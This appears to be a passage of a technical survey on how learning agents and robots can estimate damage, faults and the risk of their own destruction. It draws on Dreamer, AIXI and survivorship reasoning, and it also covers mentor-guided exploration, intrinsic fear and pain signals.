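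Engineers can instead build the hidden variable into the system. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value between 0 and 1, with

executed action = health × commanded action

A joint with a health of 0.6 delivers 60% of the commanded strength. A neural network estimates every joint's health from the last ten observations and actions, and the policy uses these estimates in choosing the next action. The network is trained in simulation, where the true health values are available to correct its estimates. *FT-WBC* (2026) similarly estimates the probability of a fault in each of a robot's 12 leg joints. Its policy receives the true fault labels for the first 3,000 rounds of training because the early estimates are little better than guesses.

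A single health value cannot describe every motor fault. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) models a floating robot with eight thrusters, any of which may weaken, die or jam open. It adds a second variable:

applied thrust = scale × commanded thrust + offset

A dead thruster has a scale of 0, while a jammed one has a positive offset, so it keeps pushing even when the command is 0. The robot may therefore notice a jammed thruster even while trying to stay still.

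Accumulated damage can also be hidden from the policy that controls the body. *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (Maass, Janzen and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in simulated bodies and gives the policy an internal risk signal to help it infer the damage.

### How Dreamer learns when an episode will end

Dreamer's world model also learns to predict whether the current episode will continue. Each time step in the agent's stored experience carries a flag, c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The model learns to predict the flag from its hidden state by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form, the agent then values its situation as

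value = reward + γ × c × later value

Hafner and colleagues set γ to 0.997. Suppose the current reward is 1 and the later value is 100. The total is then 100.7 if the episode continues and 1 if it ends. The predicted flag depends on the agent's situation, unlike a constant discount factor, so the agent can assign a lower value to a spot under the crane than to one beside it.

The model learns the flag from episodes that actually ended. A simulator can be reset to produce as many of these as training requires, but a single physical robot cannot collect examples of its own computer being crushed.

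In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and Hafner used Dreamer to train a real four-legged robot, which learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour without any resets. But a record without resets contains no episode endings, so logistic regression on it would push the predicted probability of continuing towards 1 everywhere, even where the robot could destroy itself.

The flag is also a poor measure of damage. As Christov-Moore and colleagues note, an episode can end in success as well as failure, so a flag of 0 does not always mean the robot was harmed. A robot that loses its camera but keeps working still gets a flag of 1.

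Failure labels can help a model distinguish damage from the end of an episode. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains a Dreamer-type model on recorded data in which each time step is labeled to show whether the true state has violated a safety condition. The model can then learn to predict failure from its hidden state, whether or not the episode ends. However, someone has to supply the labels, and the recordings have to include failures.

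### Learning to work with failed sensors

Zollicoffer and colleagues use a Dreamer world model to decide which sensors an agent should trust. They measure surprise as the difference between the model's descriptions of the situation before and after it uses the sensor data. When surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. The agent trains with sensors missing at random, so that a missing sensor does not itself disrupt the model.

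The researchers tested the agent in a driving simulator and corrupted up to five of its sensors at once with noise, glare, unstable brightness or delay. An ordinary Dreamer agent's score often fell close to zero or below as the failures accumulated. The agent that selected its sensors usually lost much less, although delayed images hurt every method. At least one sensor always remained intact, so the tests did not cover the case where every sensor is corrupted.

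The agent has only one camera, so it cannot switch to another sensor when an image is badly corrupted. It ignores the image and relies on its own prediction of what should be happening. Those predictions drift away from reality, so it realigns its memory when a usable image arrives. The share of corrupted images affected performance more than the severity of the corruption, as one would expect if long gaps between usable images give the predictions more time to drift.

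Selecting the least surprising sensors can exclude a working sensor and keep a broken one. If a crate swings into view of only one camera, that camera's image may be both the most surprising and the most important. A camera frozen on an ordinary view of the conveyor belt may cause no surprise at all. The rule works best when sensor failures are more common than unexpected events in the environment.

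### Learning to work with failed motors

Zhang and colleagues compared their health estimates with two alternatives. One policy trained only with healthy joints, and the other trained with the same weakened joints but received no estimate of their health. The scores for walking are average total rewards, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Simulated robot and task | Trained with healthy joints | Trained with weakened joints, no health estimate | Trained with health estimates |
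|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, a two-legged robot, on flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% success | 11.1% success | 27.4% success |
| Panda arm, picking up household objects | 40.6% success | 42.0% success | 46.5% success |

Experience with weakened joints helped little by itself. The robots did much better on most tasks when they could also estimate which joints were weak. Using a single health value for the whole body gave 82.3% of the full method's performance, so it matters which joint is weak as well as how much strength the robot has lost. These results all come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave physical robots and combined sensor and motor faults to future work. A combined fault would be harder to diagnose, because the estimates of motor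 strength depend on the robot's observations.

Their estimator also learns from true health values, which a physical robot would not have. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) does not use them. It starts with a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, and leaves that network unchanged. A smaller network compares each joint's commands with its actual movements and learns to predict how the joints and the hand will move next. A second policy uses the resulting estimate to add limited corrections.

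The same network checks each of the seven joints, so it can detect a problem in one joint after learning about it in another. Khoshnazar and colleagues trained the system with locks on four joints, then tested it with a lock on a joint that had never failed during training. Across 28 simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 24.8% to 59.3%. A same-sized network that did not treat the joints separately scored 17.4 percentage points lower. The system also recovered when the researchers used software to lock joints on a physical arm.

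Some learned controllers cope with faults without explicitly estimating them. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports tests of a flying robot whose four thrusters were set to between 80% and 110% of their normal strength. A learned policy with no training on such faults still recovered from strong pushes, though over a smaller range than before. A conventional controller that planned with a model of healthy thrusters failed in almost every test. Its model could in principle include the fault, but the controller would have to estimate the fault first.

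These results suggest that robots can learn to adapt to faults, but they show little about whether robots can learn to avoid damage. Zhang and colleagues weaken randomly chosen joints, and the thruster study draws new faults at each reset. Since the robot's own actions do not cause these faults, it cannot learn from them which actions to avoid. A workshop robot trained this way might work well with a weak elbow and still park under the crane. To also learn what causes damage, it would need a simulation in which crates, heat or overwork cause the faults.

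### Empowerment as a measure of lost control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. More precisely, it is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could send to its later sensor readings. In the notation of Salge and colleagues,

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the action, S is the later sensor reading, and I is their mutual information, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If each action has one certain outcome, the formula simplifies to

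empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes)

Suppose the workshop robot's arm can swing left or right and reach high or low. The camera can distinguish four final positions, so the arm's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the elbow jams and the arm can't change height, two positions remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the shoulder jams too, every command leads to the same position and empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

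Having more actions doesn't raise an agent's empowerment if they all have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent that has 100 such actions and zero empowerment. If one action gains a different effect, empowerment rises to 1 bit. Choosing among the 100 actions at random would convey less than 0.1 bits, because the agent would rarely pick the unusual one. Empowerment is higher because it measures what the agent could do, and so assumes the best mixture of actions.

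Empowerment measures how much a robot's actions can affect what it senses, so sensor damage can reduce it as well. If the camera fails and the robot has no other way to sense its arm, all four positions produce the same black image, and the arm's empowerment falls to zero even though both motors work. If the robot also has working joint sensors, it can still distinguish the positions, and its empowerment stays at 2 bits.

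A robot cannot tell from its empowerment alone whether its body or the world has changed. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent and its environment. A healthy arm pinned under a crate and a free arm with two dead motors both have an empowerment of zero. The robot also estimates its empowerment from its world model, so it will overestimate what it can do if it has not yet noticed a jammed elbow.

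Zero empowerment does not always mean that an agent is dead, although Salge and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. An agent in a terminal state has zero empowerment because nothing it does can change what happens next. But an agent that looks only a short time ahead can also have zero empowerment temporarily. The pinned arm has none over the next second and may have 2 bits again once somebody lifts the crate.

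## Why survival is weak evidence about what would destroy an agent

The workshop robot could learn that crates break cameras because a technician replaced the camera each time and the robot saw the next image. If a crate destroys the robot's computer, the robot receives no more images, so the only potentially fatal events in its own record are ones it survived.

### Death as a missing percept

Martin and colleagues define the chance of death at a time step as the probability that no percept arrives. An agent's model assigns a probability to each percept that could come next, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the chance of death:

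P(death) = 1 − sum of P(next percept | history, action)

Suppose the workshop robot's model gives a clear image a probability of 0.6 and a dark image 0.3, and allows for nothing else. These add up to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the chance of death. Mathematicians call predictions whose probabilities fall short of 1 in this way a *semimeasure*. AIXI cannot avoid such predictions, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output and no algorithm can identify all of those programs in advance.

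Martin and colleagues construct a second environment to prove that a reward maximiser treats this kind of death as a permanent state of zero reward. The second environment gives every ordinary percept the same probability as the original does and assigns the missing probability to a "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever. Because the added rewards are all zero, every policy has the same value in both environments.

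Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that shows the effect on choices. One action always pays 1 and is safe. Another pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts for 1/2ᵗ of its face value. Always choosing the safe action is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

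while always choosing the risky one is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The agent therefore avoids risk, although it has no goal of staying alive. If all its rewards were negative, death would have the highest value, zero, and the same calculation would lead the agent to choose it.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, with the agent assuming the worst. Reading it as death or as ignorance gives the same values when the lowest possible reward is zero. But in the example the lowest reward is 1, so an agent that assumed the worst would still expect a reward of 1 at every step after its predictions ran out. The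 risky policy would then be worth 4/3, and the agent would choose it.

The equivalence with a zero-reward state thus shows how an agent would act on a given estimate of its chance of death, but not whether the agent's experience would bring that estimate close to the truth.

### How staying alive changes AIXI's beliefs

Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to add up to 1. In the robot's case, 0.6 and 0.3 become about 0.67 and 0.33. Whichever image the robot receives, the safe version gave that image a higher probability, so the odds of the risky version fall by 10%. Only a missing percept could raise those odds, and the agent can't observe one. So the more risk an agent survives, the more strongly it believes that its environment is safe.

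They prove that, for AIXI, this process makes the estimated chance of death tend to zero on the path AIXI actually takes, whatever the true risk. The proof assumes that the true environment is computable, so that its safe version is also among the programs AIXI considers. The squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe version then have a finite expected total, however long the history, so the differences must shrink towards zero. Since the safe version gives death no probability, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death must tend to zero too.

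The theorem describes histories that never end, but few agents in a dangerous world survive for long. With a constant 10% risk of destruction at each step, about one agent in 38,000 survives 100 steps. The same convergence occurs in a world that really is safe, where the agent reaches the right answer.

Martin and colleagues use the example of a cliff to show that AIXI can still keep believing that something would kill it. Staying on the cliff is always safe, and jumping off is always fatal. If AIXI starts out sufficiently convinced of this and its rewards are positive, it never jumps. In their words, it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The hypotheses "jumping kills" and "jumping is harmless" both perfectly predict what happens while it stays on the cliff, so their relative weights never change, as with the two programs in the workshop example that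 both predicted 99 clear images.

AIXI's belief about jumping is correct, but AIXI started with that belief rather than learning it from the cliff. Its caution then kept it from testing the belief. An agent that wrongly believed a staircase was fatal would also avoid the staircase forever.

### Twenty exposures

Suppose the workshop robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either crate impacts are harmless to its computer, or each one has a 10% chance of destroying it. Surviving an impact has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. After 20 survivals, the odds that impacts are dangerous are

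0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 to 1

which is a probability of 0.12/1.12, or about 0.11. The robot multiplies this by 10% to get its estimate of the risk from the next impact, which is about 1.1%.

| Impacts survived | Probability that impacts are dangerous | Estimated risk from the next impact | Robots still working, of 10,000 in the dangerous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 5,905 |
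| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6% | 3,487 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 1,216 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% | 52 |

If 20,000 such robots were split evenly between a world where impacts are harmless and the dangerous one, then after 20 impacts all 10,000 robots in the harmless world would still work, along with about 1,216 in the dangerous world. The dangerous world would therefore contain 10.8% of the survivors. Each survivor assigns that same probability to being there, so the estimate is calibrated across all survivors.

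Each of the 1,216 survivors in the dangerous world still wrongly concludes that impacts are probably harmless, and estimates the risk from the next one at about a ninth of its true value. The other 8,784 robots could not learn from the impacts that would have corrected their estimates, because those impacts destroyed them.

No better reasoning could have helped the survivors. Consider an engineer who has the same starting beliefs as the robot and watches from a safe distance. There is a 56% chance that she will see the robot survive 20 impacts, in which case her probability that impacts are dangerous will fall to 0.108. There is a 44% chance that she will see it destroyed, and then she will be certain. Her average later belief is

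0.56 × 0.108 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.5

which is where she started. The robot can receive only the reassuring part of this evidence, and when it does, it should agree with the engineer.

The robot's estimate after twenty survivals also depends a lot on its starting belief. If it had instead started by treating every risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the formula it used for camera failures would give an estimate of 1/22, or about 4.5%, from the same record.

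### Whether survivors should correct for their survival

A similar question arises about natural catastrophes, because nobody could find in Earth's past an event that had permanently ended life. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records therefore make potentially fatal events look too rare. In their example, a supervolcano has a 1/2 chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 1/10 chance of surviving an eruption. Given that humanity survived the period, the probability that there was an eruption is only

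(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 1/11

which is 5.5 times lower than the true chance. The discrepancy grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe them out.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 compares a known chance of an eruption with the frequency survivors can expect to find in their records. People who don't know the chance also have to consider how unlikely their long survival would be if it were high. Humanity's probability of surviving 20 periods would be about 0.18 if the chance of an eruption were 1/11, but only about 6 in a million if it were 1/2. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so a long record supports a chance close to the observed frequency,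 as a long series of coin tosses would.

Thomas tests the intuition that survivors are a special case by imagining a Martian who studies Earth and would have survived an eruption that ended life there. She and a human who know the same facts should reach the same estimate of the risk. Only she could have observed a fatal eruption, but this makes no difference because neither of them did. Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial. Fatal eruptions also reduce the number of people who ever live, and some theories say this matters when someone reasons from the fact of being a particular person. He would rather revise those theories than give up the ordinary rules for reasoning about chances.

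Thomas's account fits the workshop robots, since the engineer and a surviving robot should both arrive at 0.11. Adding a correction for survival would make the survivors as a group too pessimistic. But Ćirković and colleagues are right that in a world that really is dangerous, the survivors' records understate the danger.

### Wear that a body can measure only by wearing out

Gradual wear is different from sudden destruction because the agent is still there to notice it. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, considers an agent that has only one body and doesn't know how well that body resists wear. The body's integrity, M, falls with each activity:

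new M = old M − d/κ

Here d is the wear that the activity causes in a standard body, and κ is this body's resistance. A body with twice the resistance wears half as much. According to Maass's proposition, a body can distinguish two levels of resistance only in proportion to the wear it has already suffered. It can therefore learn its own resistance only by losing some of the integrity that the knowledge would have helped to protect.

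The proof follows two bodies with resistances κ₁ and κ₂ through the same activities. Both start with the same integrity, and subtracting one history from the other gives, approximately,

M₁ − M₂ = (1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁) × total d

If the bodies have done nothing, total d is zero and so is the difference. The agent also perceives its integrity only through a noisy signal, so the difference must exceed the noise before the agent can use it.

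Suppose a robot's elbow starts with an integrity of 100 and has a resistance of either 1 (fragile) or 2 (tough). The signal has a standard deviation of 2 points. If a test is to wrongly call a tough elbow fragile 5% of the time and miss a fragile one 20% of the time, the integrity of the two elbows must differ by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, which requires a total d of 10. By then a fragile elbow has lost 10 points and a tough one 5. A signal ten times as precise would reduce these losses to 1 point and half a point, but no signal could reduce them to zero.

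The proposition assumes that wear never reverses, that it depends only on the activity and the body's current condition, and that resistance stays fixed for life. An elbow that healed completely could be tested without lasting damage. The result also depends heavily on the amount of noise. In Maass's simulated knees, a statistical model could explain 63% to 75% of the variation in resistance from the felt signal before he added noise and individual differences in sensitivity, but no more than 4% afterward. He accepts that a finer sensor would make it possible to estimate resistance again. Resistance is therefore "unidentifiable" only in the sense that it is hard to estimate, and it may not be very hard for a well-instrumented robot.

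Maass gives a separate bound for rare accidents. An agent that tries to distinguish two accident rates can mistake the lower for the higher or the higher for the lower. Over H steps, the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least

1 − H × (difference between the rates)

whatever method the agent uses. Suppose one rate is zero, the other is 1 in 1,000 per step, and the agent has 100 steps. The errors then add up to at least 0.9, when tossing a coin would give 1. An agent that began with even odds and had 100 steps without an accident would lower its probability for the dangerous rate only from 0.5 to about 0.475.

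### Partial damage

An agent can also use evidence other than its own survival, but each kind requires an extra premise. For partial damage, the premise is that minor and fatal damage lie on the same scale. Suppose the workshop robot finds that an impact of 5 joules leaves a dent 1 mm deep in its casing, and an impact of 10 joules leaves one 2 mm deep. Its computer sits 20 mm below the surface. If the depth keeps increasing in proportion to the energy, an impact of 100 joules will reach the computer, and so will the crate that lands with 294 joules.

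Damage may not increase in proportion to impact energy, since a casing that dents at 10 joules might crack open at 60. To predict its own destruction and not just damage to the casing, the robot also needs to know that the computer inside produces its decisions.

Ćirković and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for Earth's record of asteroid impacts. Small impacts leave observers alive to count them, so researchers can extrapolate from small craters to large ones.

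After a brief power cut, a robot can infer that its computer stopped, because its clock has jumped forward by 40 minutes and the parts on the belt have moved. But every power cut it remembers has ended. To conclude that one could be permanent, the robot has to assume that whatever restarted it might fail next time.

### The destruction of similar machines

A robot that sees another robot crushed gets evidence about what destroys a robot, which its own survival can't provide. To apply that evidence to itself, it has to assume that the other robot is like it.

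This premise requires more than a similar appearance. The robot sees only that the other machine has stopped moving, which could also happen if the motors failed while the computer kept running. It has to infer that the other machine had percepts and that they ended when its computer failed. It then has to infer that its own percepts depend on a similar part that is about as fragile.

Even machines of the same model can differ. As Maass points out, an agent can learn the overall rate of damage from data about a population, but not where its own body falls within that population.

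Surviving impacts can also make the robot less confident that it is built like other robots. Suppose records from a large fleet show that each crate impact destroys 10% of the robots it hits. The workshop robot is 90% sure that it is built like them, and believes that if it isn't, impacts are harmless to it. After it survives 20 impacts, its confidence that it is built like them has fallen to about 52%, and its estimate of the risk from the next impact has fallen from 9% to 5.2%. If it had been certain that it was built like them, its estimate would have stayed at 10% however many impacts it survived.

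The robot must also know how the machines it observes came to be there. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because anyone he found would have been alive whatever the diet's effects. If he had chosen ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence. Similarly, a robot surrounded by ten dented but working machines should not be reassured if technicians remove the wrecks every night.

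*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of wartime memoranda, addresses a related problem for aircraft. Much of the popular story about this work is legend. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only records of the work are the memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a memoir by Allen Wallis.

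Suppose falling tools hit 100 robots once each, and are equally likely to strike the camera mast or the computer casing. Sixty robots still work, 50 with a dented mast and 10 with a dented casing. About 50 robots should have been hit on the casing, so the 40 that stopped working were probably among them. Hits to the casing therefore seem to disable a robot about four times in five.

An engineer who knows how many robots are missing can make this inference, but a lone survivor with a dented mast can't. The tool had a 1/2 chance of hitting the robot's mast whether or not a hit to the casing would have been fatal, so the dent doesn't change the odds that a casing hit is fatal.

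Even good records of damage to other bodies can mislead if they come from unusual conditions. The Moon preserves craters much better than Earth does, but Ćirković and colleagues note that most of its large ones date from an unusually heavy bombardment about four billion years ago. Those craters are therefore a poor guide to the usual rate of impacts. Similarly, damage records from a fleet that worked under a badly maintained crane would be a poor guide to the risk elsewhere.

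### Testimony and training text

Engineers can tell a robot what they know from design documents, materials tests and earlier wrecks. Suppose a technician warns the robot that crate impacts could destroy its computer, and that she gives this warning 95% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by 19, which more than offsets the evidence from 27 survivals. After 20 survivals, it would raise the robot's probability that impacts are dangerous from 0.11 to about 0.70.

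The extra premise is that the technician's warnings depend on the facts. If she warned every robot about everything to protect the company from lawsuits, the factor would be 1 and the robot would learn nothing from her warnings. The robot also has to understand that "your computer" refers to the machine it runs on.

A robot controlled by a language model, a network trained to predict text, may have learned a lot about destruction from other people's reports before it first moves. Its training text is likely to include accounts of dropped phones, burnt-out hard drives and fatal accidents. The people who wrote the text were alive, but many of them had seen other people die or machines break, so it includes the kind of event that is missing from the robot's own record.

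This evidence helps only if the text is accurate and the robot resembles the machines it describes. The model must also connect those descriptions to the computer it is running on. A model could correctly complete a sentence about what happens to a crushed computer and still steer its own casing under a crane if nothing linked the sentence to its choice of actions.

The text could also suggest the wrong comparison. Human death is permanent, but somebody may be able to reload a language model from a copy on another machine. If the robot reasons from accounts of human death, it may treat an interruption as the end, while accounts of software with backups may lead it to underestimate the harm of losing a computer that holds the only copy of its memory. The right comparison depends on how the robot's own system is installed and backed up, and text written before the robot existed is unlikely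 to contain that information.

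## Learning about danger without being destroyed

Surviving can teach a robot little about what would destroy it, and engineers' warnings may not cover the building where it ends up working. To do its job well there, it has to try new things, some of which could destroy it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction.

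### Trying everything

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons, one that pays out two-thirds of the time and one that pays out a third of the time. The strong standard requires its probability of pressing the better button to approach 1, while the weak standard allows it to keep returning to the worse button forever, as long as the fraction of steps it spends there shrinks to zero.

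Both standards compare the agent's performance with the best possible from its current state. A robot that has lost an arm only has to do as well as a one-armed robot can. A crushed robot meets both standards automatically, because no policy could do better from that state.

The standard is still dangerous because it requires an agent to keep repeating risky actions. Suppose the workshop robot has parked under the crane 50 times and never earned anything special. A second workshop could have behaved identically so far, but give the maximum reward at every step after the robot parks there a 51st time. This second workshop is computable, and nothing in the robot's record rules it out. If the robot never parks there again, it will fall short of the best possible value in the second workshop forever. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to park there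 a 51st time. The same argument applies to the 52nd time and every later one.

Cohen and colleagues prove the general version, which they call the "Try Everything" lemma. If a situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable course of action from it infinitely often, for any given number of steps. If each visit to the crane has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving n visits is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

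The lemma depends on the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. If the robot already had such rewards, it could gain nothing better from the imagined workshop and could stop exploring. The assumption still allows occasional maximal rewards.

The robot can escape destruction only if it loses all opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always destroy itself. The label doesn't always fit. If engineers removed the crane and every other hazard, the robot would also lose the ability to destroy itself, but it might still sort parts perfectly well.

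The theorem also sets no time by which the agent must be destroyed. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) had already built an agent that meets the strong standard, and they point out that an agent can explore less and less often and still explore infinitely many times. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore about 14 times, on average, in its first million steps. If each exploration had a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving those million steps would be about 87%.

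### When every mistake is recoverable

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. A simulator that resets after every crash has much the same effect.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption is worse than an ordinary simplification. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is different. But an algorithm designed as if every mistake were recoverable has no incentive to avoid the ones that aren't, so on a physical robot it would try the crane as it would anything else.

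The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the uncertain action never gives a reward and 1/4 that it does so immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to a maximum of 1, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 0.5, so the agent tries the uncertain one. If that action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.99 to its never giving a reward. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying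 it, even if the rewards would have begun at step 101.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An agent in a dangerous world also has to leave some actions untried, even though it might miss out on something good.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

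Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action it currently expects to earn the most reward, or hands control to a mentor, who could be a person. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control.

Mentee measures learning by how much its beliefs would change, both about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. For a yes-or-no question that one observation would settle, the expected information gain in bits is

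−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the agent's current probability of "yes". This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. A robot that is already nearly sure where the technician would drive it has little reason to ask.

Mentee is guaranteed to defer to its mentor with a probability that tends to zero, and to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run. Its starting beliefs contain a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would eventually learn more than that. Once it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, it changes its behaviour if it is earning less. The proof assumes that Mentee gives some initial weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy, and that it does not become more and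 more farsighted.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Each square had a 0.2 probability of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. Mentee also lost some reward when the mentor led it away from the rewarding squares, because it was slow to return to them.

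The experiment gave the mentor exactly the knowledge that Mentee lacked, so it shows how an agent can use a trustworthy guide but not how to find one. The guarantees also don't make Mentee safe when it acts on its own judgement. Suppose a technician mentors the workshop robot and never parks it under the crane. The robot will never go there to explore, but it will also get no direct evidence of what happens. If it wrongly concludes that it could sort more parts under the crane, it may drive there for the reward.

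The technician could instead watch the robot and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the technician can recognise every danger as it arises. But people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if a robot began one.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes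 are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its shortfall in safety shrinks to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) covers agents whose actions change the situations they later face, and limits how far those situations can drift from the ones the mentor would have reached.

An agent without a mentor can sometimes decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies this case in a model where a single action can do unlimited harm but only limited good. The average loss of its cautious algorithm shrinks to zero, as long as the situations the agent meets keep coming from the same distribution. If the company installed a new kind of crane, the workshop robot's situations would no longer meet that condition.

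### Learning to fear what comes before a catastrophe

A robot could also learn from warnings that come before damage. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) proposed an early method to fix a problem with deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Such a network usually trains on a limited store of recent experience. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the store. The network's estimates then drift, and the agent makes the same mistake again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it drops out of the store along with the example. Forgetting a catastrophe is a different problem from the one a lone robot faces with fatal damage, which it can't survive to learn from.

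Their solution adds a second network, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states within that radius go into a lasting store of dangerous states, and the earlier states of the episode go into a store of safe ones. The fear network trains on equal numbers of both. The main network then learns from the target

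reward + best later value − λ × fear

where λ sets the strength of the fear. The subtraction changes the quantity that the agent maximises, so a fear term might in principle become a goal of its own.

On toy problems, the fearful agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely, while ordinary deep Q-networks kept returning to it. Fear also improved performance in several Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe.

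There is a proven limit on how much a well-trained fear can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the average reward per step falls by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With the same λ, a robot whose best policy takes it into the danger zone 40% of the time could lose up to 0.2.

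The method requires someone to specify which states are catastrophes, and the agent has to continue training after it reaches them. This is possible in an Atari game, where the player has more lives, but the workshop robot could not continue after crushing its only computer. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses the same idea and estimates how fearful the agent should be from its recall of past interactions.

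### Artificial pain

A *pain signal* is an internal signal that rises with strain or damage and arrives before the part fails. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written more than a century ago, robots feel almost no pain and fail to protect themselves, so one of their makers proposes adding it (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026, *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes for a Skin-Covered Robot Arm*).

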